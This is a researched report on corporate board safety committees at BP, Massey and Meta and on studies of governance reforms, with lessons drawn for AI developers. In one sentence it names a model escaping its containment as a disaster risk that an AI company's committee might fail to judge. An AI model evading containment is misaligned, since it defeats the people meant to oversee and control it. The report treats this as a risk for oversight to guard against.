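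BP tied managers' pay to performance contracts that gave more weight to measures such as drilling speed and completed wells than to safety. The safety measures were mostly injury counts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board argued that directors who did not see the significance of these incentives could not challenge them.

Investors had even less information than the committee. In the annual report for 2009, the chief executive, Tony Hayward, wrote that the injury rate had fallen 20% in a year and that major refining incidents had fallen 90% since 2005. The report did not give the number of major incidents. It also had no figures on how often fluid or gas had forced its way into a well (a "kick", which can lead to a blowout) or how quickly crews had responded. No regulation required BP to publish such figures, and its competitors did not publish them either.

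The investigators called it a "legitimate question" whether an independent director who understood drilling could have improved oversight at Macondo, and concluded that the board was less effective than it might have been. The presidential commission on the spill looked at the whole industry and argued in *Lessons Learned*, part of its report, that "maintaining the public trust" would require changes in corporate culture and management behaviour as well as in drilling technology.

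Transocean had a board safety committee too. It met once in 2010, the year of the accident, while the audit committee met 17 times. The company then paid executives bonuses for "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". This was true by its own measures, the rate of recordable incidents and their potential severity, but the chief executive later apologised.

### Massey's court-ordered committee

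Massey's committee had stronger legal backing than BP's. In 2006, a fire at the company's Aracoma mine in West Virginia killed two miners. The next year the Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust, a Massey shareholder, brought a derivative suit accusing the directors of failing to make the company obey mine safety and environmental laws. A West Virginia court approved a settlement in June 2008.

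The settlement required Massey to form a safety and environmental committee of the board. The committee had to report to the full board every quarter on whether the company was complying with mine safety law (Strine, 2011, *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*). Massey also agreed to appoint vice presidents for best safety and environmental practices and to send shareholders an annual report on social responsibility, according to the law firm Motley Rice. The reforms were to last five years (Midpage, 2013, *Manville Personal Injury Settlement Fund v. Don L. Blankenship*). Massey's board could not have dissolved the committee before then without defying a court.

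The settlement left the existing directors in place. *Mercier et al v. Blankenship et al* (2009), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, listed Dan Moore and E. Gordon Gee as members of Massey's Safety, Environmental and Public Policy Committee. Moore had been a director since 2002 and Gee, a university president, since 2000, so both were on the board during the events that led to the lawsuit.

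In the same year, federal mine inspectors issued Massey 10,653 citations and orders for safety violations, a record for the company. The number of citations had risen every year since 2005. The independent directors later said they had been encouraged by Massey's rate of violations per inspection day, which was close to the industry average, slightly above it in 2008 and slightly below it in 2009. They attributed the rising total to stricter enforcement across the industry, citing the minutes of a February 2009 board meeting.

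On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. It was the deadliest American mining accident in 40 years.

The state's governor commissioned Davitt McAteer, a former head of federal mine safety, to investigate the explosion. His report, *Upper Big Branch* (2011), concluded that Massey could have prevented it. The ventilation did not clear methane from the mine, workers had not spread enough crushed limestone to stop coal dust from igniting, and the company had not maintained the water sprays that put out small fires. Inspectors had cited the mine for ventilation failures in every month of 2009, and senior managers told miners who raised the problem, "Don't worry about it."

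McAteer acknowledged that Massey had introduced some new safety measures, such as reflective clothing, but found it "woefully short" on basics like ventilation. He said the company knowingly broke the law while telling the public that it exceeded the industry's safety standards. Massey disputed the report, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Massey Disputes Critical State Report* (2011).

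### The chief executive's hold over the board

Most of Massey's directors were independent by the usual tests. But for ten years they worked under Don Blankenship, who was both chairman and chief executive. One senior subordinate called his style "autocratic". In a 2005 memo, he told the superintendents of Massey's underground mines to "run coal" and ignore anyone who asked them to do anything else, such as build the structures that direct air through a mine. A few days later he wrote in a second memo that he had not meant to put profit above safety. In 2007 a jury awarded $2 million to a former Massey safety inspector, who said the company had fired him for reporting hazards to the government.

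The lead independent director, the retired admiral Bobby Inman, had been on the board since 1985, according to Open Casebook. He agreed with Blankenship that the federal mine safety agency favoured unions and was targeting Massey because its mines were not unionised. The agency's thousands of citations against Massey were a source of information that management did not control, but directors who thought the inspectors were biased had a reason to discount them.

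Inman and his fellow directors left Blankenship in charge for eight months after the explosion. In August 2010 they appointed two new independent directors, Linda Welty and Robert Holland, as an advisory committee with its own lawyers. By November the two had told the board that safety procedures were inadequate across all Massey's mines and that they were worried about keeping Blankenship. He left in December with about $12 million in severance. Welty and Holland also proposed a panel of outside safety experts, but the board put this off because it was trying to sell the company.

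This is some of the strongest evidence about the older committee. Two directors with no history at Massey took about three months to reach a conclusion that the board had not acted on in the two years since the settlement. But their task was easier because 29 people had died by then and everyone knew there was a problem.

### The Delaware court's view

The Manville trust sued Massey's directors again within about two weeks of the explosion, as Claims Journal (2010) reported. Other shareholders sued in Delaware. When Massey agreed to merge with a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources, the Delaware plaintiffs asked the Court of Chancery to block the deal, because they would probably lose the right to pursue the directors if it went through.

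The judge was Leo Strine, who later wrote the Blue Bell opinion. He refused to block the merger, but he considered the claim that Massey's directors had breached their oversight duty. The directors could point to a committee, regular discussion of safety and a "Hazard Elimination Program", which was far more than Blue Bell's board had. Strine still saw "little doubt" that the claim would survive a motion to dismiss, because the facts supported an inference that the independent directors had chosen to "go through the motions". They had taken many steps after the settlement, but in his account had directed none of them at Blankenship or the rest of top management.

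He added that it was hard to predict whether the shareholders could prove bad faith at a trial. The case never went to trial. The claims passed to Alpha when it bought Massey, the case was inactive for five years, and in 2017 the Court of Chancery dismissed it because the plaintiffs no longer had the right to sue. By then, Alpha had agreed to pay $209 million to settle with the Justice Department, according to the law firm Robbins Geller.

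### Measures that reassured the wrong people

Some safety committees fail because they hardly function. The committee at Pike River Coal in New Zealand was supposed to meet at least every six months, but it had not met for 13 months when the company's mine exploded in 2010. Its members had no experience of underground coal mining, and the board never learned of an insurance survey that had warned of a methane explosion. The committees at BP and Massey are more instructive because both companies had working systems for reporting safety to the board.

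Directors at BP and Massey mostly saw safety through figures and explanations from the managers they oversaw. A manager whose bonus depends on the injury rate will pay attention to injuries and report them, and a board that sees the rate fall every year will believe the company is getting safer. BP's combined figures could also hide a dangerous refinery, and Massey's company-wide violation rate could hide the Upper Big Branch mine. In 2009, federal inspectors issued 48 withdrawal orders there for serious violations that Massey knew or should have known about, nearly 19 times the national rate.

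Massey's preferred measure, violations per inspection day, was also weak because it may stay flat or fall even as total violations climb, if inspectors visit a troubled mine more often. The directors could have compared both figures with the inspectors' account of how serious the violations were, which did not depend on management.

An AI company could easily make the same mistake. It can count how often its model gives users a harmful answer in everyday conversations, and it should want that number to fall. But like an injury rate, that number does very little to help a safety committee judge the chance of a disaster, such as someone using the model to build a weapon or the model escaping its containment.

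Directors can ask for better figures. The British electricity company Scottish Power reviewed process safety indicators at monthly meetings at every level, from the individual plant to the board. In 2012 Judith Hackitt, who chaired Britain's safety regulator, praised Scottish Power's board, saying it had "led the way". Managers still supplied the figures, but these covered the hazards that could cause a disaster, and directors could trace them to a particular site.

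### The accidents that did not happen

A history drawn from accident reports will make safety committees look worse than they are. People know about BP's and Massey's committees because of the disasters, but if a committee gets a corroded pipe replaced before it bursts, nobody holds an inquiry.

BP can make some use of this argument. Deepwater Horizon was an offshore accident, while most of the advice after Texas City concerned refineries. Major refining incidents fell by 90%, and the committee and its adviser may well have helped to prevent some explosions. However, federal workplace inspectors returned to Texas City in 2009 and found 439 violations that they classed as wilful. These were not the faults behind the 2005 explosion, but BP agreed in August 2010 to pay a record $50.6 million for failing to fix problems there. The refinery had prompted the reforms, and both events occurred during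 Wilson's five-year term. Directors still have to make managers fix the problems that an independent adviser identifies.

Criticism of Massey's board hardly depends on hindsight. The company's violations were on the public record month after month, so the criticism would have been just as fair the day before the explosion. The case against BP's committee also rests on more than the accidents. The Baker Panel studied how information travelled through the company and found faults at refineries that had not exploded.

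A period without accidents also doesn't prove that a safety committee works. The Baker Panel warned that it may only make people complacent. A company that looks can find some evidence of prevention, such as overdue inspections that were completed, well kicks that crews caught early, and work that directors stopped until it was safe. If a committee published this evidence, employees and regulators could judge its work before an accident happened.

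## Meta's privacy committee: independence ordered by a regulator at a founder-controlled company

Massey's settlement required the company to have a safety committee but did nothing about Don Blankenship's control over the directors. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tried to reduce similar control at Facebook (now Meta). Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking its privacy promises and to set up a privacy committee of its board. The FTC also negotiated rules about who could sit on the committee, how members could be removed and what they had to be told.

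### Why the FTC wanted a committee

Since 2012, an FTC order had barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy and required it to run a privacy programme, which an outside firm had to assess every two years. In March 2018, journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used a personality quiz to collect the personal details of millions of Facebook users. The FTC investigated and accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order, for example by letting users believe they could restrict their information to friends when outside developers could still collect it.

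The outside assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had not prevented the violations. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) pointed out that the firm was reviewing Facebook's privacy programme when they occurred. He added that companies pay the firms that monitor them, so the firms' incentives may be poor.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, was both chairman and chief executive, and he held shares with extra votes. A shareholder lawsuit, *Facebook Complaint* (2019), put his voting power at more than 53.3%, although he owned about 16% of the company's equity. Chopra put Zuckerberg's voting power at nearly 60%. Either figure is a majority, so Zuckerberg alone could decide who sat on the board.

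Facebook's board had already voluntarily expanded its audit committee's job to cover privacy, including compliance with the FTC's order, according to Open MIC's *Following pressure from shareholders, Facebook board adopts new focus on privacy*. But the board could have reversed that change at any time. The FTC wanted a committee that dealt only with privacy and that Facebook could not abolish. It announced that this would end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions.

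### Choosing and removing the members

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) required a nominating committee of independent directors at Facebook to decide which directors were independent and to choose who sat on the privacy committee. At most companies the full board does both. Facebook's board could not appoint or remove a member of the privacy committee unless the nominating committee recommended it.

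The nominating committee also had to confirm that each member could understand privacy policies and compliance programmes, and had relevant experience. BP's safety committee, by contrast, had no independent member with a drilling background before Deepwater Horizon.

Boeing's board can remove a member of its safety committee at any time. Facebook had to give its privacy committee members much stronger protection in its certificate of incorporation for as long as the order lasted, which would be at least 20 years. Shareholders could remove a director for good-faith work on the committee only with two-thirds of all votes, even if they gave some other reason to get around the rule. With 60% of the votes, Zuckerberg would have needed about one in six of the remaining votes to remove a director for that work.

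This protection has a large gap, because it applies to removal and not to elections. Facebook's directors stand for election every year, so Zuckerberg could wait a few months and vote against a director who had annoyed him. He could do the same to members of the nominating committee, who choose the privacy committee. Chopra thought the two-thirds rule mattered little, since shareholders hardly ever remove a director in the middle of a term. (At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors, so the founders cannot do this.)

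### Briefings and the outside assessor

Management must brief the privacy committee every quarter on the state of the privacy programme, compliance with the order, any serious new risks, and any risks raised at earlier meetings that persist. Facebook's managers would breach a legal order if they left out one of these topics, whereas Blue Bell's managers could tell their board about food safety when they chose to.

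The committee's second source of information is the assessor, an outside firm that examines the privacy programme every two years. Facebook chooses the firm, but the committee and the FTC must both approve the choice, and Facebook cannot dismiss it unless most of the committee agrees. The assessor meets the committee at least once a quarter, with management absent for part of the meeting. The assessor receives a list of the company's recent privacy decisions at least three weeks before each meeting, so it has time to review them.

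The assessor may not base its findings mainly on what management tells it. Facebook must send each finished assessment to the FTC within ten days. If the FTC asks for the documents behind an assessment, the assessor must hand them over and cannot claim confidentiality or legal privilege. At BP, the independent adviser whom the board hired after Texas City reported to the board. Facebook's directors know that a regulator will read the same assessment they do, which makes ignoring it riskier for them.

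The committee also approves the appointment of the employees who run the privacy programme, and Facebook can remove them only if a majority of the committee votes for it. This resembles an audit committee's power over the outside auditor, and it should make a privacy officer less afraid of giving the directors bad news.

Facebook must write a report on each new or changed product that poses a serious privacy risk, including which safeguards it rejected and why. The order requires Facebook to send a quarterly summary of these reports to the chief executive and the assessor but, oddly, not to the committee. The directors may therefore have to rely on briefings for the information they would most need to challenge a launch.

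### Zuckerberg's signature

The chief executive and the company's privacy compliance officers must certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. A false assurance from a chief executive to an ordinary board committee is unlikely to be a crime. Zuckerberg could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification, according to Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips*, which explains why the three approved the settlement.

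Zuckerberg's certifications carry less legal risk than they seem to, because the order lets him rely entirely on his own knowledge, certificates from his staff and summaries of the company's reports. If his staff assured him that the company had complied, a prosecutor would struggle to show that he had lied. Chopra also thought the comparison with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was weak. Executives who certify a company's accounts measure them against accounting standards, while Zuckerberg certifies that Facebook has followed a set of procedures.

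### The dissents and the majority's reply

The FTC approved the settlement three to two, along party lines. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two Democrats, feared that it "leaves the American public vulnerable", as Common Dreams (2019) reported.

Chopra, the other dissenter, called the committee "largely powerless". It could not veto any management decision, such as a plan to combine Facebook's data with that of Instagram and WhatsApp, and its members owed their duties to shareholders rather than users. He thought the order as a whole made Facebook document risks without limiting the data it could collect. He compared this to ordering carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide whether to install them.

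He also objected that the settlement released Zuckerberg and the other directors and officers from FTC claims over breaches of the 2012 order, although the majority cited no deposition of any of them. He added that the $5 billion penalty might be less than Facebook had gained by breaking the rules.

The majority replied that the FTC could get only what it could win in court or negotiate. The agency had not accused Facebook of having an illegal board structure, so a judge was unlikely to order any change to the board, let alone take away Zuckerberg's votes. The largest penalty a court had awarded in a contested FTC consumer protection case was $168 million. Simons and colleagues also argued that critics should not judge the committee in isolation, because it was one of five overlapping checks. The others were certifications by the chief executive, certifications by the compliance officers,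 the assessor and the FTC itself, so if one check missed a problem, another might catch it.

This is a good defence of settling, but it doesn't show that the committee would work. The majority went too far in claiming that the order would "extinguish" Zuckerberg's ability to make privacy decisions unilaterally. Facebook has to review a new product and adopt safeguards before launching it, but the company decides which safeguards are enough, and the committee has no vote on the launch. Chopra gave the committee too little credit. It has some real power because it can stop the chief executive from firing the privacy officer.

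### The first assessment and the 2023 allegations

A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020. The consulting firm Protiviti, which Facebook hired as assessor, finished its first assessment in June 2021. Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, Michel Protti, told the FTC that the 230-page report confirmed the order had been "a watershed moment" and had led to substantial investment. But Protiviti found gaps and weaknesses in the programme and wrote in its summary that "substantial additional work is required", according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*.

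In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the order. It relied heavily on the assessor's findings and said the number and seriousness of the weaknesses created "substantial risks to the public". Outsiders could not judge this because the FTC had blacked out much of the public version, including the details of Protiviti's findings, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023) noted. The FTC also alleged that Meta had misled parents about Messenger Kids, a chat app for children. Coding errors had let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

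Meta said it had spent "vast resources" on an industry-leading privacy programme and accused the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, of using baseless measures to antagonise American business (Insurance Journal, 2023). American Action Forum, a policy institute, objected more specifically that the FTC was judging the programme by Protiviti's 2021 report, the first of a series, when the programme had since had two more years to improve. That objection to the evidence seems fair, though the FTC could answer that Meta had agreed to have an effective programme from the start.

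The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also proposed to bar the company from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), a critique by lawyers, objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". In 2019 the FTC had given nobody the power to stop a launch. Four years later it proposed giving that power to the outside assessor rather than the committee of directors.

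Meta went to court to stop the FTC from reopening the order. In March 2024 a judge refused to pause the proceedings and called the company's claim of irreparable harm "exceedingly weak" (Insurance Journal, 2024). In a separate case about who had authority over the settlement, an appeals court revived Meta's challenge after a lower court had dismissed it. In April 2026 the government was opposing a new request to halt the FTC's proceedings (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). In November, Meta's lawyer was still arguing that the federal court in Washington, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The FTC's allegations remain unresolved more than three years after it made them.

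### The shareholders' trial

Shareholders had also sued Facebook's directors in Delaware on the company's behalf. They claimed that the directors had knowingly let Facebook violate the 2012 order, and that the company had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. They wanted the defendants to repay more than $8 billion in fines and other costs. This oversight case went to trial in July 2025, and the two sides settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified.

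The $190 million settlement, payable to Meta, was less than the $237.5 million Boeing's directors agreed to and under 4% of the FTC's fine. As at Boeing, the lawsuit concerned the board's conduct before the new committee existed, so it is little evidence of how well the committee worked. Because the parties settled, the public did not get to hear Zuckerberg and his directors answer questions under oath about what they knew, as a full trial would have required. Chopra had wanted the FTC to question them under oath in 2019.

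### What enforcement added, and what Zuckerberg's votes still decided

The FTC's order made the privacy committee more permanent than a voluntary one. Meta's board cannot dissolve it, drop its quarterly meetings or dismiss the assessor over an embarrassing report. Massey's committee also had court backing, but only for five years, and no outside assessor reported to both Massey's directors and a regulator.

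The assessor's link to the regulator has had the clearest effect. Protiviti wrote an unfavourable report, Meta had to send it to the FTC, and the FTC used it to seek tougher rules. None of this required the committee to confront Zuckerberg. The committee may have pressed management hard in private, but outsiders can't easily see what part it played. This is a reason for AI companies to let an outside evaluator report to a regulator as well as to the board.

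After the order, directors still needed Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats. Sale (2023), in *Monitoring Facebook*, argued that Zuckerberg ran the company as if it were his own private business and appeared to override its internal controls. She asked whether and when outsiders should impose governance controls on a company that can harm people well beyond its shareholders. The FTC had imposed some, but the directors who applied them had the same legal duties as before, because the order expressly left those duties unchanged. A director who thought a product was bad for users but good for shareholders had no new duty to oppose it.

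Enforcement was also slow. A committee with the power to stop a launch can do so within hours, while the FTC has spent years in court over whether it may change its own order. That delay would matter more at an AI company, which might release several new models before a court ruled.

### Who came to trust Meta

Regulators did not come to trust Meta more. The FTC asked for harsher terms three years after the order took effect, and government lawyers were still defending its right to do so in 2026, long after Khan had left. States also brought their own cases. Meta settled one with California in December 2025. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, including about data privacy and its investigation of app developers after Cambridge Analytica (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). Meta argued that the state had proved no harm.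 The next month a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*), five times the FTC's penalty.

The committee met in private, so it gave users little reason to change their minds about Meta. Privacy advocates who followed the case closely said in a joint letter, EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, that the 2020 order appeared to have been ineffective, though they acknowledged that they did not know the full extent of the violations.

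Investors reacted well to the settlement at first. Eric Null of New America's Open Technology Institute complained that the stock market had rewarded Facebook for it, according to the Benton Institute's *Reactions to FTC's $5 Billion Settlement with Facebook for Privacy Violations*. But the share price may have risen only because investors had feared a bigger fine or tighter limits on the company's use of data. Some shareholders had been asking for years to weaken Zuckerberg's control, and the settlement left him with enough votes to defeat them.

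## What studies of many companies show

Shareholders seemed to welcome Facebook's privacy settlement, but one company's share price can rise for many reasons. People also mostly write case histories after disasters. Comparing many companies over several years, including some where nothing went wrong, can partly avoid both problems. Too few AI developers have safety committees for such a study, so the evidence comes from studies of accounting scandals, data breaches, workplace injuries, carbon emissions and banks.

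### Investors after an accounting scandal

*Restoring trust after fraud* (Farber, 2005) examined whether companies that improve their boards after a fraud regain their credibility. It compared 87 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had identified as manipulating their accounts with a control group. In the year before the fraud came to light, the 87 companies had fewer outside directors, fewer audit committee meetings and fewer financial experts on those committees than the control group. Three years after the fraud came to light, they had about as many outside directors as the control group, and their audit committees met more often.

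Neither the number of analysts covering the companies nor the proportion of shares held by institutions such as pension funds rose. Farber took this to mean that the companies still had a credibility problem. Yet the companies that improved their governance had better share returns, even after Farber allowed for differences in profits.

Farber suggests that investors valued the reforms. But companies with good prospects may have found it easier to recruit good directors, in which case their shares would have done well anyway. Companies that collapsed soon after their fraud could not appear in the three-year comparison, so the later results cover only companies that survived.

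The reforms that companies adopt after a scandal may also miss its cause. Marciukaityte, Szewczyk and colleagues (2006), in *Governance and Performance Changes after Accusations of Corporate Fraud*, found that companies accused of fraud between 1978 and 2001 put more outsiders on their boards and monitoring committees. However, Agrawal and Chadha (2005), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, compared 159 US companies that had restated their earnings (corrected figures they had already published) with 159 similar companies that had not. They found no relation between the independence of a company's board and audit committee and whether it restated.

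Chakravarthy, DeHaan and Rajgopal (2014), in *Reputation Repair After a Serious Restatement*, studied more than changes to the board. They read the press releases of 94 companies before and after a serious restatement between 1997 and July 2006, and those of matched companies over the same periods, and identified 1,765 actions meant to build a reputation. Andrews (2014), in *Ed deHaan*, a Stanford article about the research, reports that the 94 companies announced 898 such actions in the year after restating. They aimed 216 at local communities, 189 at customers and 54 at employees. The rest, just under half, were for investors and lenders, and included new executives, better internal controls and changes to governance.

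Share prices rose by about 2% on average when a company announced one of these actions, after the researchers adjusted for wider market movements. Investors also reacted more strongly to the earnings reports of the companies that did the most, which suggests that they believed the figures again. But the average covers many kinds of action, so it doesn't show the effect of a new committee alone. The sample also left out bankruptcies, according to *Post-Restatement Rebuilding Actions*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, so companies whose efforts failed completely are missing. The largest gains, of more than 3%, followed share buybacks and special dividends, which give investors money but would do nothing for someone worried about safety.

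Other researchers have measured how long the distrust lasts. When investors doubt a company's accounts, its share price moves less in response to its reported profits. Accounting Today (2014) described a study by Xia Chen, Qiang Cheng and Alvis Lo in which this weaker response lasted 11 quarters after a material restatement, but only four or five at companies that took steps to restore their credibility. *An Empirical Analysis of the Decline in the Information Content of Earnings* found no weakening at companies that changed how they governed their financial reporting. Lenders stayed wary for longer. For the first eight years after a restatement, they charged companies that had misreported their accounts interest margins that were 20% to 86% higher, according to Georgia Tech (2019).

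### Technology committees and reported breaches

Research on data breaches is relevant to AI safety committees, which may have to oversee the protection of models from theft. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) covers breaches from 2005 to 2014. Companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than those without one. Recently formed committees and external attacks accounted for most of the difference.

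A committee can raise the number of reported breaches while making the company safer. Suppose hackers break into a company ten times a year, and it notices and reports four of the break-ins. Its board forms a committee, which gets the company to buy better defences and monitoring. Hackers now break in only eight times a year, but the company reports six of the break-ins because it notices more of them.

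Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017), in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, concluded that companies with a board technology committee were more likely to detect and report breaches. They followed large and medium-sized US companies from 2005 to 2013, which gave them 9,633 company-years (one company observed for one year) and 127 breaches. Boards had a technology committee in 3.9% of the company-years with a breach and 2.4% of those without, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers adjusted for size, profitability and other differences, but only five of the breaches were at companies with a committee, which is very little to base a conclusion on. They also had no count of undetected breaches, so they could not directly test whether companies with committees detected a larger share.

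Results in this field can change with the sample. A 2017 paper linked chief executives with IT expertise to more reported breaches, while a later study by the same researchers, *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, linked them to fewer.

Higgs and colleagues also found that when outsiders breached a company, its shares lost less value if it had a technology committee. A committee seems to be worth something to shareholders after a breach, even if nobody can show that it prevents breaches. Investors may have expected the committee to help the company recover, or they may have been responding to something else about such companies, such as larger security budgets.

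### Why a raw comparison misleads

Companies in trouble have more reason to form a safety committee, as Boeing did after two crashes. A simple comparison of companies with and without committees is therefore a comparison of riskier companies with safer ones. This selection bias can make a useful committee look harmful.

Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 200 are troubled and 800 are sound. Without a committee, a troubled company has a 20% chance of a serious incident each year and a sound one has a 4% chance. Suppose a committee halves the risk at either kind of company, and 150 of the troubled companies form one but only 100 of the sound ones do.

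| | With a committee | Incidents | Without a committee | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled companies | 150 | 15 (10%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Sound companies | 100 | 2 (2%) | 700 | 28 (4%) |
| All companies | 250 | 17 (6.8%) | 750 | 38 (5.1%) |

The bottom row shows more incidents at companies with committees, 6.8% against 5.1%, even though every committee has halved its company's risk. Researchers can see the effect only if they compare troubled companies with other troubled companies, and sound companies with other sound ones. In practice, they often can't tell which companies are troubled and which are sound.

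Pennsylvania gives companies a 5% discount on workers' compensation insurance if they have a certified safety committee of workers and managers. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (2010) found that companies with higher injury rates were more likely to join. These were not board committees, but boards also respond to problems. After a data breach, companies tend to improve their governance, according to *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches*, and to add IT oversight to the audit committee's charter, according to the American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance*.

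Company size causes a similar problem. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) found that attackers more often succeed against larger and more visible companies. These companies can also more easily afford an extra committee.

Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of any differences between companies that stay constant. Frank did this in a doctoral dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, using 70,606 company-years of data and 1,080 breaches from 2004 to 2021. In the raw comparison, most of the governance measures, such as specialised committees and expert directors, were associated with more breaches. When Frank compared each company with itself, cybersecurity committees were associated with significantly fewer breaches.

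This is some of the better evidence that a specialised committee can help, but it isn't conclusive. A company that forms a committee after an unusually bad year will probably have a better year afterwards even without one. It may also replace its security staff and software at the same time.

### When the law forces boards to change

A new law or stock exchange rule offers a fairer test, because it makes companies change their boards whether or not they are in trouble. In 2003 the two main US stock exchanges began to require that most directors be independent and that audit, pay and nominating committees be fully independent. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) summarises a study by Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang that compared companies that had to change their boards with companies that already complied.

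The study covered 377 companies from 1996 to 2008, 88 of which had to make their boards more independent, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. Injury and illness rates at the 88 fell by about 9% of the sample average, relative to the others. The chance that one of their sites would violate federal safety standards dropped by 17% of the average. The companies also spent more on safety and more often tied the chief executive's pay to it. But the gains came mostly at companies with many long-term, employee-friendly institutional investors. Guo and Wang conclude that independent directors protect workers mainly when the big shareholders want them to. This gives reason to doubt that independent directors will protect the public from a company whose investors want it to move fast.

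The 88 companies also began with injury rates well above the others', so they had more room to improve. *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a conference paper that used the reforms of the same period, found instead that injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards, and that those companies became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. The paper suggests that outside directors may care more about the next set of earnings. Until someone explains why the two studies disagree, nobody can be confident that independence alone makes workplaces safer.

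After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required large banks to have a board risk committee. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) used data from 2003 to 2018 and found that banks the Act forced to adopt a committee did not become less risky. Banks that had set one up voluntarily before the Act were less prone to extreme losses, although their share prices were more volatile overall. Among these banks, those whose committees had more expertise in risk also tended to have fewer bad assets and better returns for the risk they took.

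Banks that choose to have a risk committee may already manage their risks carefully, which could make the committees look more effective than they are. The researchers also interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees and concluded that these committees actively monitored management and did not simply approve its proposals. The chairs were describing their own work, so this is weak evidence that the committees were effective. They also complained that tasks set by regulators took up much of their time, which is more believable. If a regulator orders a company to form a safety committee, compliance tasks could leave the committee little time for hard questions.

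### Committees that please investors

Investors can approve of a sustainability committee, which oversees a company's effect on the environment and society, even when the company's environmental results are no better. *Board Sustainability Committees, Climate Change Initiatives, Carbon Performance* (2023) found that companies with such a committee had a higher market value but did not seem to do better at cutting their emissions. It also linked climate initiatives that consisted mostly of processes, such as policies and targets, to both higher market value and higher emissions. According to the paper, this supports the view that many companies adopt these measures for show.

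Companies produce their own emissions figures, so these have the same weakness as breach reports. Permatasari, Rosyidah and colleagues (2025) studied 1,033 company-years in five Southeast Asian countries between 2018 and 2023. Companies with sustainability committees disclosed higher emissions, which the researchers attribute to greater transparency. The same figures could therefore come from a company whose committee does nothing or from one whose committee makes it count honestly.

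A committee's effect may depend on its task. *Sustainability-Focused or Unfocused CSR Committees* (2026) found better environmental performance among industrial companies listed in Milan only where the social responsibility committee focused on sustainability. In Australia, SafeWork NSW's *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders* linked a board committee on social responsibility to better workplace safety among the 200 largest listed companies. Both results are correlations, and well-run companies may simply have more committees.

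### Directors who owe the chief executive

Formal independence rules are based on directors' jobs and payments. Some researchers instead count how many directors joined the board after the current chief executive took office. They call these directors "co-opted", on the theory that people feel loyal to whoever was in charge when they got the job. A co-opted director may meet every formal test of independence.

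The research that Hasan and Miah review in *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* (2024) suggests that co-option predicts board behavior better than formal independence does. *Board co-option and employee welfare* found that US public companies with a larger share of co-opted directors were less committed to their employees' well-being between 1996 and 2017. *Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that independent directors who joined the board before the chief executive took office strengthened the company's social commitments.

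These findings are also correlations. A long-serving chief executive will have more co-opted directors and may differ from a newcomer in many other ways. The measure is also of little use at a company whose founder has always run it. Every director of Meta joined after Mark Zuckerberg became chief executive, so they all count as co-opted, whether or not they would stand up to him.

Directors' experience may also matter. *Appointing Charity Directors in Response to ESG Incidents* (Gertsberg, Jung and Zhang, 2026) studied companies that responded to an environmental, social or governance scandal by appointing directors who had run charities. Share prices rose when the appointments were announced, and incidents then declined, especially those involving the workforce. To address selection bias, the study used the number of people with charity experience living near each company, which affects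 whom the company can recruit but should not directly affect its safety. However, areas with many charities may differ in other ways. Only directors who did not sit on too many boards made a difference, which supports the worry that part-time directors are too busy.

### What employees and the public think

Investors are easy to study because share prices record their reactions within minutes. Based on the evidence, a company can reasonably expect visible reforms after a scandal to help it win investors back, though the evidence doesn't show how much a committee would contribute. But investors' approval is poor evidence that the company is safe for everyone else.

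Some of customers' distrust shows in their behavior. After a data breach, banks lose deposits and other companies lose sales, according to *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches*. But customers may return for reasons other than trust, such as lower prices or the nuisance of switching, and none of these studies tests whether a new committee brings them back.

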